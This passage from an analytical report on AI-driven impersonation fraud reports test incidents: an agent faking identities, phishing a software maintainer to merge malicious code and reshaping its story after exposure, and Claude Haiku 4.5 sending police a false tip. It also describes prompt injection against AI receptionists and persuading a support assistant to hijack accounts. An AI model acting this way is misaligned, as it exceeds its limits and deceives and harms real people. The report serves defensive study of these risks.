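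The software would have to become cheaper and more persistent, since ViKing gave up when people put it off. Handing the victim to a human scammer to complete the fraud should be easier, because people are used to call centres transferring them.

Phone companies could slow the growth of AI impersonation calls by refusing numbers to bulk callers, and AI providers could do so by closing the callers' accounts. A gang might also have too few specialists to complete the scams. If software found more promising victims than the specialists could handle, adding phone lines would achieve little until the software could complete the scams too.

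Several signs would show that AI agents were taking over work from human scammers. Small language communities would start to receive many fluent scam calls. Police would find compounds with few openers, the workers who make first contact with targets, unlike the Myanmar operation where 87% of the staff did that work. Investigators would see many simultaneous calls that used the same pretext but different wording.

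Decoy phone lines could also test callers directly. Orlov suggests asking something unrelated to the call, because a scripted robot keeps returning to its topic with stock phrases. A sensible answer does not prove that the caller is human. But if hundreds of calls arrived at once in the same voice and most callers answered sensibly, the most likely explanation would be an autonomous system.

### Agents run whole campaigns

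INTERPOL says that agentic AI can already plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns, "from reconnaissance to ransom demands". The mention of ransom suggests extortion after a computer break-in more than phone fraud, and the claim that AI can do this is not evidence that anyone has used it this way.

A campaign across text, voice and video would need an agent that kept one identity consistent for weeks, remembered what it had told each victim in each channel, and recovered when someone became suspicious. On video calls, its face would have to react to what the victim showed it. People would also have to supply phone numbers and bank accounts and, in some frauds, collect cash or gold in person, which a language model cannot do. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints about scams in which couriers collected cash or gold, with losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint.

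So this outcome depends more than the others on things that better AI does not provide. Police and banks can also target the payments. INTERPOL runs a stop-payment mechanism called I-GRIP, and its new task force will pursue the finances of scam centres. Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026), in *Scams in the US are at a record high*, found that the United States lags some other countries in holding banks and social media companies responsible and in regulating the cryptocurrency that scammers use.

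Signs of full automation would include a single persona that talks to hundreds of victims at all hours in several languages, and gangs that recruit account holders and couriers but nobody to chat with victims. The clearest sign would be logs from a seized server showing that a theft ran from first message to payment without a human operator.

The closest thing to a demonstration of the planning was unintended. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent sent emails under invented names and posted endorsements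 from accounts it controlled. When a user exposed the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history, called the malicious part an accident and timed new endorsements to look independent.

The agent failed because people were careful. It used only text, and software maintainers expect to inspect a stranger's code. Still, it kept up a false story across several accounts and changed it after being caught, which ViKing never had to do. Agents in separate test runs also found one another's messages on the code-sharing site GitHub and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

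### Deception with no criminal behind it

The agent tried to deceive a human as one way of solving a security puzzle, though nobody had told it to. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, which ordinary users cannot disable. A faulty instruction made some puzzles look impossible, but the behaviour also appeared in runs with correct instructions. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions, 17 involved Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

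One possible excuse is that the agent thought the people were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. So even if an agent sincerely believes its target is fictional, that may be little protection for real people.

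A milder case involved a police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real site. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general.

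On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the tip on 18 July. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records list the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September.

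Anthropic thinks that Claude was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. Claude still wrote the message as a human witness, with an invented memory. But this was far from live impersonation, because Claude did not copy a particular person, hold a conversation or pursue a goal that depended on being believed. The AISI agent came much closer, since it tried to get something from a specific person and kept up false identities to do so.

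The AISI agent mainly lacked a phone line and a voice, and developers can now buy both for their agents. Impersonation with no criminal involved may therefore be most likely during ordinary tasks. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a contract, and the company will speak only to the account holder. An agent that works around obstacles might claim to be the account holder. Anthropic calls this tendency to work around obstacles "persistence" and found it behind most of the actions in its report. No such phone call is publicly known, but companies could test their agents for this behavior before giving them a phone line.

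### Machines on both ends of the call

The company receiving such a call may also use an AI agent to answer it. Gupta reports that AI receptionists now start at under $50 a month, and argues that a well-configured one is harder to deceive than a person. It does not feel sympathy for a sobbing caller, fear a chief executive or get tired at the end of a shift, and it produces a transcript of every call.

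The argument holds only if software outside the language model enforces the rules. If the software prevents the receptionist from resetting a password until a call-back has succeeded, the caller cannot get around the rule by persuading the receptionist, but if the rule is only a written instruction to the model, a caller can try to persuade the model to break it. Gupta cites attackers who persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to add an email address they controlled to other people's Instagram accounts, and then passed the assistant's own verification.

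Agents also have weaknesses that human staff lack. In prompt injection, an attacker gives a model text that it wrongly treats as instructions. The attacker can say the text aloud or plant it in a customer record that the agent will read during a later call. An angry or frightened tone of voice can also bypass some speech models' safety filters, according to research Gupta mentions, so emotional pressure may still work on agents.

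When AI agents are on both ends of a call, the attack becomes more like ordinary hacking. An autonomous caller can try many approaches cheaply, and one that works on a company's AI receptionist may work on every company that uses the same product. Human receptionists don't share weaknesses in this way. An attacker could also run up a business's bill just by calling repeatedly. One service that Gupta lists charges $1 for each call beyond the first 15 a month, while ViKing's calls cost 38.5 cents each.

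### From fraud to larger harm

Calls to help desks are the best-documented way for a phone call to lead to something worse than a theft. Gupta cites the incident-response company Mandiant, which found that voice phishing began 11% of the 2025 break-ins for which it could identify a starting point, and 23% of those involving cloud services. Email phishing began 6%. The casino company MGM Resorts put the impact of one break-in at about $100 million, and industry reporting traces that break-in to a call to an IT help desk.

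None of these figures shows that the callers used AI, so the figures describe what human callers already achieve. An autonomous caller could try hundreds of help desks within the same hour. This matters because intruders move fast. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike measured 29 minutes between first access and the move to other systems.

The victims could include essential services. The FBI says that the ten most reported types of ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays, hit critical manufacturing, healthcare and government facilities hardest. The $32 million in losses it reports for all ransomware usually doesn't include lost business or staff time, so it is a poor measure of what a hospital loses when it can't use its records. But an intruder who gets a password reset still has to move from an office account to critical systems, which takes other skills and often fails.

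People impersonating officials could do damage in a crisis. *FBI warns of torrent of scams and deepfakes* (Collins, 2026) reports an October warning, ahead of the US midterm elections, about attempts to steal data and money. An attacker with other aims might call a mayor or a duty engineer during a flood or an attack, using the voice of someone with authority over them. Calling back to check the caller's identity could fail because the lines were busy.

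A false broadcast reaches people who can publicly contradict it, as happened with the fake Biden calls, but a private call to one official may go undetected until that person has acted. However, orders with grave consequences usually need written or authenticated confirmation, and no live AI impersonation is publicly known to have caused such harm.

Loss of trust would cause harm more slowly. People already ignore most unknown callers, and the players in Müller and Choong's listening game had become worse at recognising genuine voices. A hospital calling with urgent results or a bank calling with a real fraud warning faces the same suspicion. Distrust also protects people, so the harm falls mainly on those who cannot easily switch to an app or a message.

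Fraud can also finance violence. INTERPOL says terrorist groups in parts of Africa have raised money through scams, especially cryptocurrency scams.

### Why it may stay costly crime

There is a good case that none of this is catastrophic. The MGM and Fideuram cases each involved roughly $100 million, which is serious for one company but small for a national economy. Banks and courts also stopped or froze more than half of the money from Fideuram.

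Thieves have reason to keep banks and phone service working, because they would lose their income if banks stopped paying out or people stopped answering calls. They must also deceive each family separately, whereas a computer worm spreads by itself. This gives banks and phone companies time to respond as the thefts accumulate.

Estimates from Russia suggest that losses from phone fraud need not rise with the volume of calls. Orlov cites estimates by the bank Sber of about five million fraudulent calls a day and 280 to 285 billion roubles stolen in 2025. The number of calls did not fall, but thefts had stopped growing by the end of the year. These are one bank's estimates, and they do not show which measures worked.

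The remedies are also ordinary. Call-backs, second approvals and enforced delays need no scientific advance.

This reasoning is strongest for thefts from households and ordinary companies. Crime that is costly to commit can still ruin people. Mendoza and colleagues describe a widower who lost $800,000 to a woman who did not exist, was left repaying $185,000 in loans, and then heard from another scammer who offered to recover the money.

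This argument is weaker for attackers who want disruption, such as a hostile state, because they have no interest in keeping banks or hospitals running. It also relies on attacks arriving slowly enough for defenders to learn from the early ones. If a thousand help desks received the same skilled call within an hour, none could learn from an earlier victim, so their safety would depend on rules already in place. Human callers can already exploit help desks that lack such rules, so adding them is worthwhile even if autonomous callers never become common.
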